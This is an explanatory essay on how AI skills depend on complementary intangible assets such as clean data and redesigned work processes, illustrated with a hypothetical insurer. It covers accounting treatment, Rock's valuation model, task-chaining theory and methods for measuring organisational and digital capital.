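# Complementary intangible assets and the business value of AI skills

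## What AI skills need around them, and why accounts do not show it

Complementary intangible assets are the non-physical things a firm has to build before a new technology pays off: usable data, work processes that suit the technology, staff who can act on its output, and managers who can tell whether it helps. A firm can hire people with artificial intelligence (AI) skills, but it has to build most of these assets itself. Economists try to work out how much the return on AI skills depends on these assets and who receives that return. They also have to measure the assets, which company accounts mostly leave out.

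Suppose a car insurer hires six machine-learning engineers to predict which claims are fraudulent and what each repair should cost. They earn the company nothing in the first year because its old claims data isn't ready to use. The records are spread across three databases left over from two mergers, and adjusters described each accident in their own words. Half the records also lack the final repair bill, which is the number the engineers want to predict. Someone has to match, clean and complete the records before the engineers can train a model.

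Even if the engineers succeed and the model works, nothing changes while every claim still crosses the same four desks in the same order. To gain from the predictions, the insurer has to change the route so that it pays small, safe claims at once and sends doubtful ones to its best investigators. It must also decide who may overrule the model, and above what sum. Adjusters need training to interpret the scores, because even with an accurate model, three in ten customers with a fraud score of 0.7 are honest. A manager also has to compare payouts under the new route with payouts on similar claims under the old one, so that the firm can tell whether to extend the scheme or drop it.

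### The basic terms

*AI skills* are workers' ability to build, adapt or use AI systems. At an insurer, the engineers who build these systems have AI skills, and so does an adjuster who knows when to distrust a fraud score. Researchers usually count AI skills from online profiles or job adverts, so they are more likely to find the engineers than the adjuster. A *complement* is something that raises the value of another thing when a firm uses the two together. Clean claims records complement the insurer's engineers, who could do little there without them.

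Those records are also an *intangible asset*, something without physical form that cost money to build and yields returns for years. *Organisational capital* is the part of a firm's intangible assets in its processes, management practices and division of work. It includes the new claims route and the rule on who may overrule the model.

Much of the spending is *sunk investment*, money that the firm cannot recover by selling what it bought. The insurer could resell its servers, but nobody would buy a claims route that fits only the insurer's own policies and offices. In *Engineering value*, a study of technical talent at publicly traded firms, Rock (2022) makes the same point about company culture, which a firm can hardly sell off in parts. The firm also bears an *adjustment cost*, the output lost and money spent while it changes how it works. For some months the insurer runs both claims routes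 side by side, its best adjusters are away on courses, and unsettled claims pile up.

Firms across the economy use a *general-purpose technology*, which keeps improving and prompts its users to invent further things. The insurer got machine learning from outside but invented the new claims route itself, and a hospital or a shipping line would need to invent something quite different. Rock judged in 2022 that AI looked like a general-purpose technology at an early stage.

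The last term is *total factor productivity*, the output that measured labour and capital do not account for. Reed College's *Information Technology and Productivity* describes how economists calculate its growth. They subtract the growth of the inputs from the growth of output, weighting each input, usually by its share of costs. If the insurer settles 10 percent more claims with 3 percent more staff hours and 5 percent more equipment, and wages make up three-quarters of its costs and equipment the rest, the inputs have grown by 3.5 percent and total factor productivity by 6.5 percent. Much of that 6.5 percent may come from the clean records and the new route. Their contribution is in the remainder because nobody counted them as capital.

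### Electric motors and office computers

Factories adopting electric motors once had the same problem as the insurer. The Stanford economist Paul David gave the best-known account in a 1990 article, "The Dynamo and the Computer". *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an essay published on his death, recalls that motors supplied less than 5 percent of factories' mechanical drive in 1900, two decades after the light bulb. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain why early adopters gained so little. They often added a motor to a plant built for steam, where it turned a shaft that drove a group of machines, because scrapping a serviceable building was unprofitable. In the 1920s firms built new plants with a motor on each machine. They could now arrange the machines on one storey in the order of the work, and stop one department without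 halting the rest. Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929, after some three decades below 1 percent. David and Wright also credit cheaper electricity and a steep rise in wages, which pushed firms to reorganise labour as well.

Computers brought a similar delay. Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996), in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, attribute it to the need for co-invention, meaning the experiments and discoveries by which users make a technology valuable. They tracked whether 12,545 establishments that had mainframes in 1989 moved to networks of smaller machines. Change was slow because organisations had to rework how they operated, including job definitions and dealings with suppliers, and complex or one-off applications made this harder. The data did not support two popular explanations,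 lock-in by IBM and other vendors and resistance from computer departments protecting their own position. The evidence is indirect, since Bresnahan and Greenstein inferred the organisational difficulty largely from the software each site ran and did not observe anyone redesigning a job. Bresnahan told Stanford News that he expected finding the best uses of computers to take even longer than it had for motors, because white-collar work varies more between organisations than factory work does.

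### How accountants treat the spending

An accountant can record spending as an expense, which reduces this year's profit, or as an asset, which goes on the balance sheet and has its cost charged against profit over the years the firm uses it. Most of what the insurer spends to support its engineers' work is recorded as an expense, so it does not appear on the balance sheet as an asset.

The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes the accounting rules that companies follow in much of the world outside the United States. Its *IAS 38 Intangible Assets* lets a firm record an intangible asset only if the asset is identifiable, meaning that the firm could sell or license it separately or holds a legal right to it. The firm must also control the asset's benefits, expect to receive them, and be able to measure the asset's cost reliably. Trained adjusters don't meet the control requirement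 because they can resign. A general improvement in how the insurer runs isn't identifiable, and its cost is hard to separate from ordinary running costs. The standard explicitly treats spending on training and on reorganising all or part of a firm as an expense.

A new process can qualify as an asset, but usually only late in its development. The firm must first show, among other things, that the process is technically feasible and that the firm has the resources to finish it. In the board's example, a company spends 1,000 on a new production process, 900 of it before the date on which it can meet the conditions. It records an asset of 100 and may not add the 900 later, however well the process turns out. Yet if a rival bought the insurer, much of what the insurer had expensed would enter the rival's books, either as named intangible assets or as part of goodwill, the portion of the purchase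 price that the buyer cannot assign to identifiable assets.

American rules differ in detail but have much the same effect. Deloitte's *Accounting for AI Costs Associated With Internal-Use Software Development* explains that firms capitalise (record as an asset) the direct cost of coding and testing software for their own use once a project qualifies, but generally expense training, maintenance and data conversion. Data conversion includes cleansing existing records, according to EisnerAmper's *Capitalizing Internal-Use Software*. KPMG's *Software data costs* (2026) says that a firm can generally capitalise data that it licenses for continuing use, but generally expenses data that it generates itself. Firms also expense process redesign, even when a contractor does it as part of a software project, according to *ASC 720-45*, a glossary entry from the software vendor Quantify. The United States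 revised its software standard in 2025 but did not change the treatment of training and data migration, as KPMG's *FASB issues final ASU* notes.

Here is how a $15 million project at the insurer might look under the American rules. The sums are invented; the treatment is not.

| What the insurer pays for | Cost | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Coding and testing the prediction system | $3 million | Asset, once the project qualifies |
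| Licence for repair-price data, which the pricing team also uses | $1 million | Asset |
| Cleaning old claims records | $4 million | Expense |
| Redesigning the claims route | $3 million | Expense |
| Training adjusters and managers | $2 million | Expense |
| Work lost while both routes run | $2 million | No entry of its own; profit is lower |

The balance sheet gains $4 million, and the other $11 million makes the insurer look less profitable while the project lasts. Once the new route starts to work, the error reverses, because profits rise and their only visible source is some software and a data licence.

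There are decent reasons for the rules. A lender who seizes a failed insurer's property cannot sell a claims route, and a manager who could declare every reorganisation an asset could easily inflate profits. Equity analysts seem to recognise these problems. For the IFRS Foundation's *Exploring user information needs* (2026), staff held 22 in-depth discussions with them. Almost all the analysts found it hard to connect a company's intangible spending with its results, but most did not want more of that spending on the balance sheet. They worried about judgement, auditing, manipulated earnings and comparisons between firms. They preferred a finer breakdown of what companies spend, and some requests covered training costs.

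The accounting rules will change slowly. The IASB's *Intangible Assets* (2026) reports that twelve of the board's thirteen members voted on 19 November 2026 to start a targeted review of what firms may record and to work on better disclosure. The board has not yet changed the rules. The American rules also remain unchanged after the Financial Accounting Standards Board took up the subject in May 2026, although accounts of that meeting differ. Bloomberg Tax's *Tech Innovation Accounting Project Tabled for Now by US Board* (2026) reported a vote against adding a project on research and development, while Deloitte's *FASB Holds May 13 Meeting* (2026) describes continuing staff research and no decision.

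Rock points out that researchers can use things they can count, such as the technical staff a firm employs, to infer investment that the accounts leave out. Others use Tobin's q, the ratio of a firm's market value to the cost of replacing its recorded assets. Productivity figures have the same gap because they count the hours staff spend cleaning records as input but don't count the clean records as output. This is one source of the early dip and later rise that economists call the productivity J-curve.

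### Value, ownership and timing

Because accounts leave out so much, people can easily confuse three questions about AI skills: whether they create value, who keeps that value, and whether it shows in today's output or only in expected profits.

The engineers and everything around them create value for the insurer if it loses less to fraud or settles claims at lower cost than it would have without them. In *Can Engineers Boost Corporate Value?* (2018), an MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy interview about an early version of his study, Rock distinguished value to the company from value to workers, consumers and society. These can diverge. If competition forces the insurer to cut its premiums, drivers benefit instead. If the model merely helps the insurer turn away risky drivers, other insurers take on the losses and society may gain nothing.

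Suppose an engineer's work saves an insurer $500,000 a year. If every insurer had clean records and a suitable claims route, each would be willing to pay up to $500,000 for that engineer, and competition would push the salary to that level, leaving nothing for shareholders. Rock starts from this case, in which perfectly competitive markets pay workers the full worth of their skills. If only one insurer has done the groundwork, the engineer's best offer elsewhere might be $300,000, which leaves $200,000 a year for the engineer and the insurer to divide. A very productive engineer can therefore be worth nothing extra to shareholders, and you can't tell from a high salary whether they benefit.

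Timing causes a different confusion, because share prices respond to the profits investors expect. The insurer's shares could jump when investors decide that its claims route will raise profits in five years, before it has settled any claims faster. Rock found that firms with more AI skills had markedly higher market values, but changes in those skills between 2014 and 2017 did not explain changes in the same firms' revenue productivity over those years. This is consistent with returns that were still to come, but also with investors being too hopeful or with valuable firms being able to afford more AI staff.

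According to the 2018 interview, Rock found that an additional engineer at a publicly traded American firm was associated with about $854,000 more in market value. But when he tried to estimate the causal effect of adding an engineer, he could not distinguish it from zero. Firms that already have the data and the processes have more reason to hire engineers, and their market value reflects those assets too.

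## Theory: who earns the return on AI skills, and what changes when they get cheaper

Suppose a firm can hire people with AI skills, redesign a work process, do both, or do neither. The table shows hypothetical yearly gains from each choice, in millions of dollars, before subtracting the costs of hiring and redesign.

| | Old process | New process |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI skills | 0 | 2 |
| With AI skills | 1 | 8 |

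AI skills add 1 with the old process and 6 with the new one, where they raise the gain from 2 to 8. The skills and the new process are complements, meaning each adds more when the firm has the other. The new process adds 2 on its own but 7 at a firm that already has the skills.

Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Complementarities and Systems*, give the formal definition, which they credit to the economist Francis Edgeworth. Let f(s, p) be the firm's gain, where s is 1 if it has the skills and 0 if not, and p is 1 if it has the new process and 0 if not. Skills and process are complements if

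f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) ≥ f(1, 0) − f(0, 0).

Here that means 8 − 2 ≥ 1 − 0. Mathematicians call a function with this property supermodular. This definition only requires choices that can be ranked from less to more, so it works for a claims route, which an insurer can't install in small increments. Textbooks often use calculus instead, defining complements by how a little more of one input changes the return to a little more of another. With three elements, such as skills, process and clean data, you can check one pair at a time. Milgrom and Roberts warn that reducing a choice to two options may hide an alternative that changes the answer. For example, the insurer might buy fraud detection as a finished service.

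### Why one change at a time can fail

If each change costs the firm 3, the skills alone lose 2 and the process alone loses 1, but the two together gain 2. A manager who hires the engineers first and sees a loss has read the figures correctly, but would be wrong to cancel the rest of the plan, because completing it would turn the loss into a gain.

Milgrom and Roberts used this logic to explain why foreign companies got so little from copying single Japanese management practices, while some that adopted many at once did well. Even a firm that knows every change it needs usually has to make them in sequence, and it may perform worse than it did at the start until the last one is in place. *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, a review of the evidence on complements in organisations, also notes that tightly linked practices can make a firm harder to change.

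In the same example, cheaper skills can lead the firm to redesign its process. If redesign still costs 3 but the skills cost 7, doing both loses 2, so the firm does neither. If the cost of skills falls to 4, doing both gains 1, so the firm does both, even though redesign costs the same as before. Milgrom and Roberts show that, in general, a change that favours one complement never reduces the best amount of the others, and each increase strengthens the case for increasing the rest. *IT, Organization and Labor Demand* applied the idea to computers, treating their falling prices as the cause of a cluster of investments that included reorganising work.

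### Who keeps the gain

Who gets the gain depends, as with the insurer's engineer, on what other employers would pay, which depends on whether the skills or the new process is scarcer. Suppose each firm needs one team of specialists. If 500 firms have the new process and only 100 teams exist, firms will bid up to 6 for a team, and shareholders will keep almost nothing of what the skills add. If 1,000 teams exist and only 100 firms have the new process, most teams must work for firms with the old one, where they add 1. Competition among the teams then holds pay near 1 everywhere, and each firm with the new process keeps about 5.

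The management scholar David Teece argued in *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986) that when an invention is easy to imitate, the profit may go to the owners of certain complementary assets rather than to the people who developed it. A standard example is the CAT scanner, the medical X-ray machine that the British company EMI brought to market in the 1970s. *Appropriating the Returns from Innovation* attributes EMI's later failure to a strategy that neglected both the ease of imitation and the specialised assets the product needed. Rivals such as General Electric already sold and serviced equipment in hospitals.

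A further condition in Teece's later chapter, *Capturing Value from Technological Innovation*, is whether the industry has settled on a dominant design. The chapter also explains that protection from imitation depends on the nature of the technology as well as the law, since patents often protect less in practice than in theory.

AI skills are easy to imitate in this sense, because they spread through courses, textbooks and free software, and nobody can patent knowing how to train a model. A complement earns a firm little unless it is scarce and hard to copy as well as useful. The insurer's engineers need servers, for example, but every other insurer can rent the same servers at the same price.

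### From a worker's decision to a firm's value

Rock builds a model that starts with a worker deciding whether to learn an AI skill. She earns w(0) without it and w(1) with it. Learning costs her 1/θ, where θ is her ability, so able workers learn more cheaply. She learns the skill if

w(1) − w(0) ≥ 1/θ.

If money is measured in units of $100,000 a year, a skill that raises pay by $50,000 brings a gain of 0.5, and everyone with an ability θ of 2 or more learns it. Suppose an easier tool then halves the cost of learning, from 1/θ to 0.5/θ. At the same pay, anyone with an ability of 1 or more would now learn. As more people learn the skill, the pay premium shrinks, say to $40,000, and the threshold settles at 1.25, so more people have the skill than before and each earns less for it.

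In Rock's notation, the number of specialists is N(1 − F(θ*)), where N is the number of workers, θ* is the ability above which learning is worthwhile, and F(θ*) is the share of workers below it. For simplicity, he assumes that skills wear out each period, so workers must repeatedly choose whether to learn. Employers who want more specialists can raise pay or make learning cheaper. Google made learning cheaper in November 2015 when it gave away TensorFlow, its software for building deep-learning systems, which learn patterns from large amounts of data.

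The other half of the model is the value of the firm:

V = Σ λK.

For each kind of asset, K is the amount the firm has and λ is its shadow price, the value that one more unit adds to the firm once it is installed and working. The firm's value is the sum of λK over all its assets. For a server, λ is close to the purchase price. Investors put λ for a working claims route above the cost of its parts, because a rival who wanted the same route would have to pay for those parts and also go through months of disruption.

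The insurer built its route expecting to pay a certain salary to the specialists who run it. If investors come to expect lower salaries, they will expect the route to deliver the same service at a lower running cost, so its λ rises while K stays the same. Rock compares this to refinancing a mortgage, which lowers a homeowner's payments on the same house.

A firm without the route has a K of zero, so a higher price for K doesn't raise its value. It may build a route now that specialists cost less, but it has to pay the going rate and give up output while building it. In the model, the prospect of such future investment doesn't by itself raise a firm's value. A firm that already owns a route gains value as soon as investors change their forecast, before it hires anyone new or cuts pay.

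### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a firm's process earns $30 million a year before paying the 100 AI specialists it needs. Each specialist's salary then falls from $200,000 to $150,000.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings before AI pay | $30 million | $30 million |
| Pay of 100 specialists | $20 million | $15 million |
| Yearly profit | $10 million | $15 million |
| Value at a 10 percent discount rate | $100 million | $150 million |

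The discount rate is the yearly return that investors require. At 10 percent, they will pay ten times a process's yearly profit if that profit continues indefinitely.

Pay falls by a quarter and the value of the process rises by half. The same 100 people do the same work, so output and productivity don't change. The extra $5 million a year is money that used to go to the specialists.

Higher salaries would reduce the value of the process, to $50 million at a salary of $250,000 and to nothing at $300,000. When a firm invests in a process that needs many specialists, its return therefore depends on their future pay.

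So far nobody has copied the process. Suppose a rival can build one for $100 million. Before salaries fell, there was no reason to, because the copy would have been worth only what it cost. Afterwards the copy is worth $150 million, so rivals start building. They stop only when a process is worth $100 million again, which means a yearly profit of $10 million. The other $5 million a year goes to customers if the new capacity pushes down prices until earnings before AI pay reach $25 million, or back to the specialists if rivals bid salaries up to $200,000 again.

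How much the first owner keeps depends on how long copying takes and what it costs. If rivals need five years, the owner collects an extra $5 million in each of those years. At a 10 percent discount rate, that is worth about $19 million today, well short of $50 million. If a copy costs $130 million, rivals stop building once the value of a process falls to that amount, and the owner keeps a gain of $30 million permanently. λ in Rock's formula also depends on what competitors would have to spend and lose to get the same asset.

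### Other reasons a firm's value might rise

After an AI skill spreads, a firm may become more valuable for reasons other than cheaper labour. Rock discusses three, each with somewhat different consequences.

| What changes | Specialists' pay | Output from the same inputs | Market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The skill gets cheaper | Falls, or investors expect it to | No change | Rises at firms that already own the complement |
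| The whole firm becomes more productive | May rise with demand | Rises, now or later | Rises for all assets specific to the firm, including those unrelated to AI |
| Each specialist becomes more productive | Rises | Rises | Could rise or fall |
| The employer has more bargaining power | Stays below what specialists add | No change | Rises where staff have few other places to go |

Higher productivity across the firm should also raise the value of its other technical skills, such as cloud computing or data science, a prediction researchers can test. For the firm to keep much of the gain, the improvement also has to be specific to it. If every insurer becomes 10 percent better in the same way, they will all bid more for the same inputs, and higher input prices will absorb much of the gain.

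The effect of more productive specialists on firms is hard to predict because the specialists can ask for higher pay. In the extreme case, one highly productive engineer could serve every firm at once and would collect most of the gain. A firm that built its process expecting to pay ordinary salaries could then lose money.

Bargaining power is the hardest of these to tell apart from cheaper skills. Say the specialists in the worked example could produce $200,000 worth of work elsewhere, but a clause in their contracts stops them from joining a competitor, so the firm pays $150,000. The process is again worth $150 million and every figure in the table is the same, but the firm's gain comes from the contract. Rock's model doesn't separate the two, because he counts a bargaining advantage over AI workers as an intangible asset of the firm. His evidence from share prices favours cheaper skills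 over higher productivity, but it doesn't rule out bargaining power, and he had no detailed pay data. A researcher would need to know what the specialists could earn elsewhere to tell the two explanations apart.

### When the complement loses its value

Cheaper AI skills help the owner of a process only while customers still want what the process does. Suppose a competitor starts settling claims from a phone video within a minute. Customers leave, and the insurer's earnings before AI pay drop from $30 million to $20 million. Even with specialists' salaries down to $150,000, its profit is $5 million and the process is worth $50 million, half its value before salaries fell.

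Rock notes that the same fixed costs can help or hurt a successful firm. The expense of building a process protects the firm from imitators. But when technology changes sharply, the firm has to bear that expense again, and its old investment may only get in the way, much as buildings designed for steam power hindered the use of electric motors. Firms founded around AI have no old processes to replace.

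A less obvious danger for the owner is that AI might do the redesign itself. If a model could study a rival's claims, clean its records and set up a working route for $20 million, then by the logic of the worked example no such route could stay worth much more than $20 million for long. The owner would lose however far salaries fell, and customers would gain. The advice to own what is scarce when skills get cheap works only if the same technology doesn't also make that scarce thing cheap.

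Some parts of the work look easier to automate than others. The insurer in the earlier budget spent $11 million on things its balance sheet didn't show, including $4 million on cleaning old records. If AI did nine-tenths of the cleaning, the bill would fall to $7.4 million. A model can draft a new route quickly, but staff would still have to spend time agreeing on it and training people to use it.

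Some evidence suggests that current models can't yet take over such work unaided. *Our latest work*, a list of publications by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, includes a November 2026 test of six models on real tasks from the group's own work. None of the models, which included Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, met the group's standard for an employee. But one small employer's tasks are a narrow sample, and a model that doesn't meet that standard can still make redesign much cheaper.

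### Cheaper people and cheaper models

Rock's model concerns the price of human skill, not the price of AI models, which has fallen much faster. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, worked out the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. That cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model did it for 0.04 cents a question.

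The price of AI falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given level, at 66 percent a quarter, and about half as fast two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that AI companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up. By their measure, the price of AI has fallen 54 times as fast as the price of electricity did in the century up to 1973.

They also caution that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. Other estimates differ a good deal. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated that the cost of a given level of performance falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year, but found that the cost of running frontier models had risen. Someone commenting under Roodman and Bye's article argued that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so subsidies may explain part of the fall.

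A company's AI bill can rise even when the price per question falls. IMD, a Swiss business school, gives the example of a unit of AI work that drops from $1 to 10 cents while the number of units needed for a job grows from one to 50, which raises the bill from $1 to $5. Uber's chief technology officer said in April 2026 that the company had used up its annual AI budget in four months, after a coding tool spread among 5,000 engineers.

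In the worked example, suppose $2 million a year in model costs has already been deducted from the $30 million. If models become 90 percent cheaper and the firm's use stays the same, it saves $1.8 million a year, which makes the process worth $18 million more. If the firm uses them ten times as much, it still spends $2 million a year, and the process gains value only if the extra use earns something. Rivals get the lower price on the same day, so a firm gains an advantage only if it has a better use for the models.

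Cheaper and better models matter more when they change how many specialists the process needs. If 60 people with good models can do the work of 100, and pay is still $200,000 each, total pay falls from $20 million to $12 million, and the process is worth $180 million until someone copies it. But each specialist now produces more, and if other employers would pay them $333,000, the firm's total pay returns to about $20 million. A model that writes code can also make AI skills easier to learn, which brings more people over the threshold in Rock's model and pushes pay back down. Whether cheap models raise or lower the price of human skill depends on which of these effects is stronger.

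The benchmark price also excludes the cost of having a person check the answer. Because the price is only four hundredths of a cent per question, that person's time may be nearly the whole cost of using AI.

### Why the order of tasks matters

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory in which checking AI's work is central. It treats a job as a series of steps that must be completed in order. A worker can do a step by hand, or let AI do it and check the result. If AI does several steps in a row, which the paper calls a chain, the worker needs to check only the final output.

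Their example has three steps. Read the numbers as minutes, and the steps as parts of the insurer's work on a claim.

| Step | By hand | One check of AI's work | Chance that AI succeeds | Expected checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assemble the file | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Interpret an unusual policy | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Draft the decision | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

The last column is the time for one check divided by the chance of success, because the worker has to try again after every failure. Considered separately, the first two steps are quicker by hand and only the third is quicker with AI. The total is 35.4 minutes.

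If AI does all three steps and a person checks only the draft, AI gets everything right 26 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.30 × 0.90). It therefore needs about 3.9 attempts on average, each with 4 minutes of checking, for a total of 15.6 minutes. The firm should let AI interpret the policy even though AI is bad at it, because stopping for a human at that step would break the chain and bring back the 25 minutes at the start.

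The result depends on the strong assumption that the worker can tell from the draft alone, in the same 4 minutes, that AI misread the policy two steps earlier. Demirer and colleagues point out that longer chains can take somewhat longer to check and still save time, as long as the added checking time is less than the step would otherwise take. But their model assumes that a check always catches a failure. At a real insurer, checks would miss some wrong decisions, and a firm with weak checks could lose more from those decisions than it gained from the time saved.

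The order of the steps matters because only adjacent steps can form a chain. Demirer and colleagues consider two steps that suit AI fairly well and two that don't. The suitable steps take 8 minutes by hand. AI does them correctly 70 percent of the time, and checking its work takes 6 minutes. The other steps take 6 minutes by hand, and AI succeeds at them 30 percent of the time.

If the two kinds of step alternate, the firm should not use AI, because even a suitable step takes 8.6 minutes of checking on average, against 8 minutes by hand. Done by hand, the four steps take 28 minutes. If the two suitable steps come one after the other, AI can do both under a single check, which takes 12.2 minutes instead of 16 and reduces the total to 24.2. The steps, staff and model are the same in both cases, so whether AI saves time depends only on the order of the steps.

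A manager or researcher who counts the share of tasks that AI can do would rate the two firms the same. Demirer and colleagues propose a fragmentation index to distinguish the two. It estimates the cost of running a workflow once the firm has placed AI as well as it can. In the index's simplest form, the part that depends on the order of steps is calculated by multiplying the success rates of each pair of neighbouring steps and adding the products. This sum is 0.63 for the alternating order and 0.79 for the clustered order, where a higher sum means a less fragmented workflow.

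They also found signs of chains in existing usage. AI does neighbouring steps more often than expected by chance, and it is more likely to do a given step in workflows where it also does the steps on either side. For many occupations they had to use a language model to order the tasks, but they got similar results from business processes that practitioners had ordered themselves. These patterns fit the theory, but they don't show that the firms earned anything from the chains.

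In the model, the firm can't reorder its steps. It can only choose where to use AI and, in the long run, how to divide the work into jobs. But the comparison shows why a good sequence of steps can be valuable organisational capital. It lets a firm get more from the same specialists, and a firm without one may have to move information, approvals and people to create it.

The theory also implies that equal improvements in AI can save very different amounts of time. In another of their examples, a task has one step that is hard for AI and one that is easy, and the two together take 14 minutes by hand. AI quality is measured from 0 to 1 by the success rate on the easy step. Below 0.5 the firm uses no AI, so improvements save no time. Between 0.5 and about 0.92 it uses AI only for the easy step, and the total time falls slowly to a little over 10 minutes. Above 0.92 it is faster to chain both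 steps, and at perfect quality the total is 4 minutes. The last 0.08 of improvement saves more time than the previous 0.42, but only if the firm rearranges its work when quality reaches the threshold.

Over a longer period, the firm can also redraw jobs, and the theory then has implications for pay. Demirer and colleagues assume that a job's hourly wage reflects every skill the job requires, even though the worker uses only some of them at any moment. In their example, a professor earns a professor's rate even while wiping the board. Suppose two tasks each need one unit of skill and one hour. One worker who does both earns 2 an hour for two hours, which costs 4. Two specialists cost 1 each, plus the time it takes to hand the work over. Splitting the job saves money if the handover takes less than two hours.

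A step inside a chain needs no human skill, and the worker at the end needs only enough to judge the result. That can make a broad job cheaper to staff, because it requires fewer skills. It can also make a narrow job cheaper, because the worker is paid less for the time spent handing work over. Demirer and colleagues conclude that jobs could become broader or narrower as AI improves. The only skill employers still pay for in a chain is checking its final output, and the wage for that depends on how many people can do it.

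## How the unrecorded assets are measured

In Rock's formula, a firm's value depends on K, the amount of each asset it has. No company publishes K for assets such as its claims route or clean records, so researchers have to estimate it from past spending, share prices, staff, managers' survey answers, or the wording of annual reports.

### Adding up past spending

Statisticians estimate a stock of machinery by adding each year's purchases and deducting wear. Researchers can apply the same calculation, called the perpetual-inventory method, to intangible assets:

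K(t) = (1 − δ)K(t−1) + I(t)

K(t) is the stock at the end of year t, I(t) is that year's investment, and δ is the depreciation rate, the share of the stock that loses its value each year. If the insurer starts with no stock, invests $10 million a year in its processes, and δ is 20 percent, the stock is $10 million after one year, $18 million after two and about $34 million after five. It levels off at $50 million, because 20 percent of $50 million is $10 million, so each year's spending only replaces the loss.

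To use the formula, a researcher has to know how much of a firm's spending is investment. Research often has its own line in the accounts, but the cost of redesigning a process usually sits in overheads, together with rent, legal fees and the chief executive's pay, so the researcher has to assume that some fraction of overheads builds lasting assets. According to Alpha Architect (2026), an investment firm, only 70 percent of companies report research spending and 40 percent report advertising, and no line in the accounts records organisational capital.

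The depreciation rate is a guess too. You can work out how fast a truck loses value from second-hand prices, but claims routes aren't resold. They also don't wear out steadily. A route may work well for fifteen years, or become useless in the month a competitor starts settling claims from a phone video.

If the insurer's overheads are $50 million a year, its stock would settle at these levels under different assumptions:

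| Share of overheads that is investment | 10% depreciation | 20% depreciation | 30% depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $50 million | $25 million | $17 million |
| 20% | $100 million | $50 million | $33 million |
| 30% | $150 million | $75 million | $50 million |

The highest figure is nine times the lowest, although both come from the same accounts. The starting stock is also a guess, but errors in it matter less. At 20 percent depreciation, only about a tenth of such an error remains after ten years.

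A researcher who applies the same assumptions to every firm can still rank them, but the ranking depends entirely on their spending, so a firm that overspends on its head office appears to have a lot of organisational capital. The method also values assets at cost, so if the insurer had paid $4 million to clean its records and they were still unusable, the stock would include the $4 million anyway.

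### Inferring assets from market value

If investors value the insurer's shares and debts at $300 million, and its recorded assets would cost $200 million to replace, the ratio of the two, called Tobin's q, is 1.5. Investors may be paying the extra $100 million for assets missing from the accounts.

To find out what those assets go with, researchers compare many firms in a regression, a statistical method that estimates how one quantity varies with another while holding others fixed. In simplified form:

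market value = a × (property, plant and equipment) + b × (other recorded assets) + c × (computers) + industry and year effects + error

If firms had no hidden assets and could install equipment at no extra cost, a, b and c would each be about 1, because a dollar of equipment would add a dollar to the firm's value. Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Yang (2002), in *Intangible Assets: Computers and Organizational Capital*, found that each dollar of computers was associated with about $11 of market value at large American companies. The usual interpretation is that most of the other $10 reflects the training and new processes that firms build around their computers, and what a competitor would have to spend and lose to reproduce them. A firm that buys another dollar of computers without that training and those processes therefore shouldn't expect its value to rise by $11.

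Tambe, Hitt and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Capital and Superstar Firms*, call these hidden assets digital capital. Using the same source of computer data, they estimated that a dollar of computers went with about $12 of market value, but the margin of error was too wide to rule out zero. They then replaced computers with information technology (IT) staff and extended the period to 1987–2016. Counting each worker as $100,000 of spending, they found that a dollar spent on IT staff went with about $14 of market value, or $1.4 million per worker. When they compared each firm only with itself over time, the $14 fell to about $9, which suggests that about a third of the original association came from lasting differences between firms.

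A rise in the value of digital capital can mean that firms have more of it or that investors pay more for the same amount. To separate the two, Tambe and colleagues adapted a method that the economist Robert Hall had used on data for the whole economy. Hall assumed that assets become more expensive to install the faster a firm adds them, and that firms keep adding them until the cost of one more unit equals what investors will pay for it. If V is the market value of the digital capital and q is its price per unit, then

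V = q × K(t)

q = 1 + α × (K(t) − K(t−1)) / K(t−1)

where α is how steeply the cost of installation rises. Suppose a firm had 100 units last year, investors value its digital capital at 150 today, and α is 3. Both equations hold only if the firm now has about 111.5 units at a price of about 1.35. Most of the gap between 100 and 150 is a higher price, and the firm's capacity to produce has grown by less than 12 percent.

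The equations require a value for α but not a depreciation rate, because they use the net change in the stock. In the example, the firm would have 118 units if α were 1.5 and 107 if it were 6. When Tambe and colleagues halved and doubled α, the estimated amount of digital capital shifted up or down, but its path over time kept the same shape.

The researchers applied the method to 277 firms that were in the data every year from 1987 to 2016. The average firm's digital capital was worth about $5 billion at the peak of the dot-com boom and about half that in the years after the crash. Much of that swing was a change in price. After 2010 the value rose again while the price stayed close to 1, which suggests that this time firms were building more of the assets. By 2016 the stock was about 25 percent as large as the firms' physical capital. The paper's abstract gives the figure as 25 percent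 of firms' assets, which would be a larger amount, but the calculation uses physical capital.

Digital capital was also highly concentrated. The less valuable half of the 277 firms accumulated almost none, while the gap between the top tenth and the rest grew. The sample excluded Google, Facebook and Amazon, which were too young to be in the data from the start. In a broader sample of 5,215 firms, which included newer companies, the gap was even larger. Most of the increase in concentration occurred in a group of industries that includes information, finance and professional services.

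These differences in digital capital between firms call for some caution because they largely reflect where IT staff are concentrated. Tambe and colleagues estimated the market value associated with each IT worker in each period, then multiplied it by the number of IT workers at each firm. Two firms with 3,000 IT workers each would therefore get the same value of digital capital in a given year, even if one had built much better systems than the other.

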